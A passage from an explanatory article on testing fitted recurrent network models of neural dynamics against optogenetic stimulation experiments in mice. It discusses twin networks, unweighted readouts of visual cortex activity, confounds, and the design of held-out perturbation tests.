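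*Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025), a conference abstract, suggests that a model that reproduces a network's activity may still fail to predict the effects of stimulating arbitrary groups of neurons. It describes a 200-unit network that had learned a delayed decision task, and several other 200-unit networks, called twins, that were trained to copy its activity unit by unit. The twins reproduced its activity and behaviour almost perfectly, but they had different connections, and the same pattern of stimulation had drastically different effects on them. Stimulation aligned with the low-rank connectivity that all the networks shared had very consistent effects.

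Both results make sense if we compare the five-unit network with the fitted version from the section on weights, in which every unit has an encoding weight of 0.72. Raising all five activities by 0.1 raises κ by 0.36 in both networks. Raising only E by 0.1 raises κ by 0.072 in the fitted version but doesn't change it in the original. A fitted network may correctly predict the effect of pushing the whole latent variable but misidentify the units that sustain it.

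### Stimulating visual neurons in mice

In *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on stimulus detection*, Bounds and Adesnik (2025) directly tested whether the neurons most informative about a stimulus have the most influence on behaviour. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, mice learned to lick a spout only when tilted lines appeared on a screen. Bounds and Adesnik recorded from the primary visual cortex to find which neurons responded to the lines, then used patterned light to activate either groups of visually sensitive neurons or random groups.

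Stimulating the sensitive groups did not change detection more than stimulating less sensitive ones. It should have if later brain areas relied mainly on the most informative neurons, as an efficient decoder would. The best predictor of a group's effect on detection was its effect on activity in the surrounding network.

Bounds and Adesnik conclude that later areas probably add up the activity of the visual cortex without giving informative neurons extra weight. With an unweighted sum, the effect of stimulation is

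Δ(sum) = change in the stimulated neurons + change in all the others

Suppose light raises the activity of 20 neurons by 1 each. If the other neurons' activity falls by 15 in total, the sum rises by only 5, and if it falls by 5, the sum rises by 15. The change in the sum does not depend on how well the 20 neurons respond to tilted lines. Comparisons with decoders supported the idea that the mice relied on this sum. A weighted readout would have detected the lines better, but the mice's performance matched that of the unweighted sum. In an earlier conference abstract, Bounds and Adesnik suggest that the simple strategy might generalise better.

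Another possible explanation is that later areas weight neurons differently, in a way unrelated to how sensitive the neurons are to this stimulus. Sensitive and random groups would then have similar effects on average, but particular groups would consistently have larger or smaller effects than expected from the total activity. Stimulating the same groups on many trials could reveal these differences.

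Experimenters also measure the effect on the network rather than setting it at random, so something else, such as the animal's state, could influence both that effect and detection. In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, stimulating visually responsive neurons helped mice detect faint stimuli and made them worse at detecting strong ones, but only when the mice were highly engaged in the task. If some groups happened to receive a larger share of their stimulation during engaged periods, they could appear more influential. Mixing the groups at random within each session and analysing engaged and less engaged periods separately would guard against this.

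The lines on the screen already drive sensitive neurons, which might also leave them less room to respond than neurons that are silent during the task. Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024), in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, found that stimulating whisker-area neurons that did not code the stimulus also biased mice's choices. Like unit F, such neurons may have influence without normally playing any part in detection.

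Group size matters too. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, mice that had learned to report the stimulation itself could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and detection stopped improving at about 37. With groups so large that detection has stopped improving, sensitive and random neurons would seem equally effective even if they were not. The number needed also fell as the mice learned, so comparisons between early and late sessions can mislead. A failure to find a difference is most convincing when the groups are small enough that detection could still improve and the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude a difference of interest.

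It is also unclear which later areas read the signal. The neuroscientist Nick Steinmetz, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that a next step would be to find out which pathways dominate in different tasks. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes a microscope that makes such an experiment feasible by stimulating chosen neurons in the visual cortex while recording from surrounding areas.

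Whatever the readout, these results and the stimulation of premotor cortex both count against choosing targets by tuning alone.

### Checking predictions against an intervention

A study that uses a fitted network to identify important neurons should keep some perturbation trials out of both the fitting and the choice of settings such as light strength. Holding out every trial for certain targets is better than holding out random trials, because a model fitted to pulses to one group can predict the effect of further pulses to that group without having the right connections. Predicting the effect of stimulating a group is much harder when the fitting data include no stimulation of that group.

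To see which predictions the recordings determine, researchers can fit several networks from different random starts, ideally with different built-in rules. They can then give the same pulse to the units that stand for the same neurons in every network and compare the results. If half of the networks predict that the choice will flip and half predict that it won't, the recordings don't determine the outcome, and those neurons are particularly informative to stimulate in the animal. Agreement between the networks is less conclusive. For example, every network fitted only to E and its copy would have to use those two units to sustain the bit.

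Experimenters who stimulate neurons with light should also record neurons that the light did not target. In the five-unit network, a long, strong opposing pulse to A lowers C's activity from 0.9985 to 0.92, while the same pulse to E leaves C unchanged. An experimenter who knew nothing about κ or the weights could therefore distinguish A from E by recording C. In a brain, recordings of non-target neurons also show whether the surrounding network amplified or suppressed the stimulation. This response can differ between groups of equally well-tuned neurons. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* reports that it depends on how the group is laid out, and *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that it depends on how many neurons the group contains. Experimenters should therefore match sensitive and random groups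 for size and spacing before attributing a difference in behaviour, or the lack of one, to the groups' tuning.
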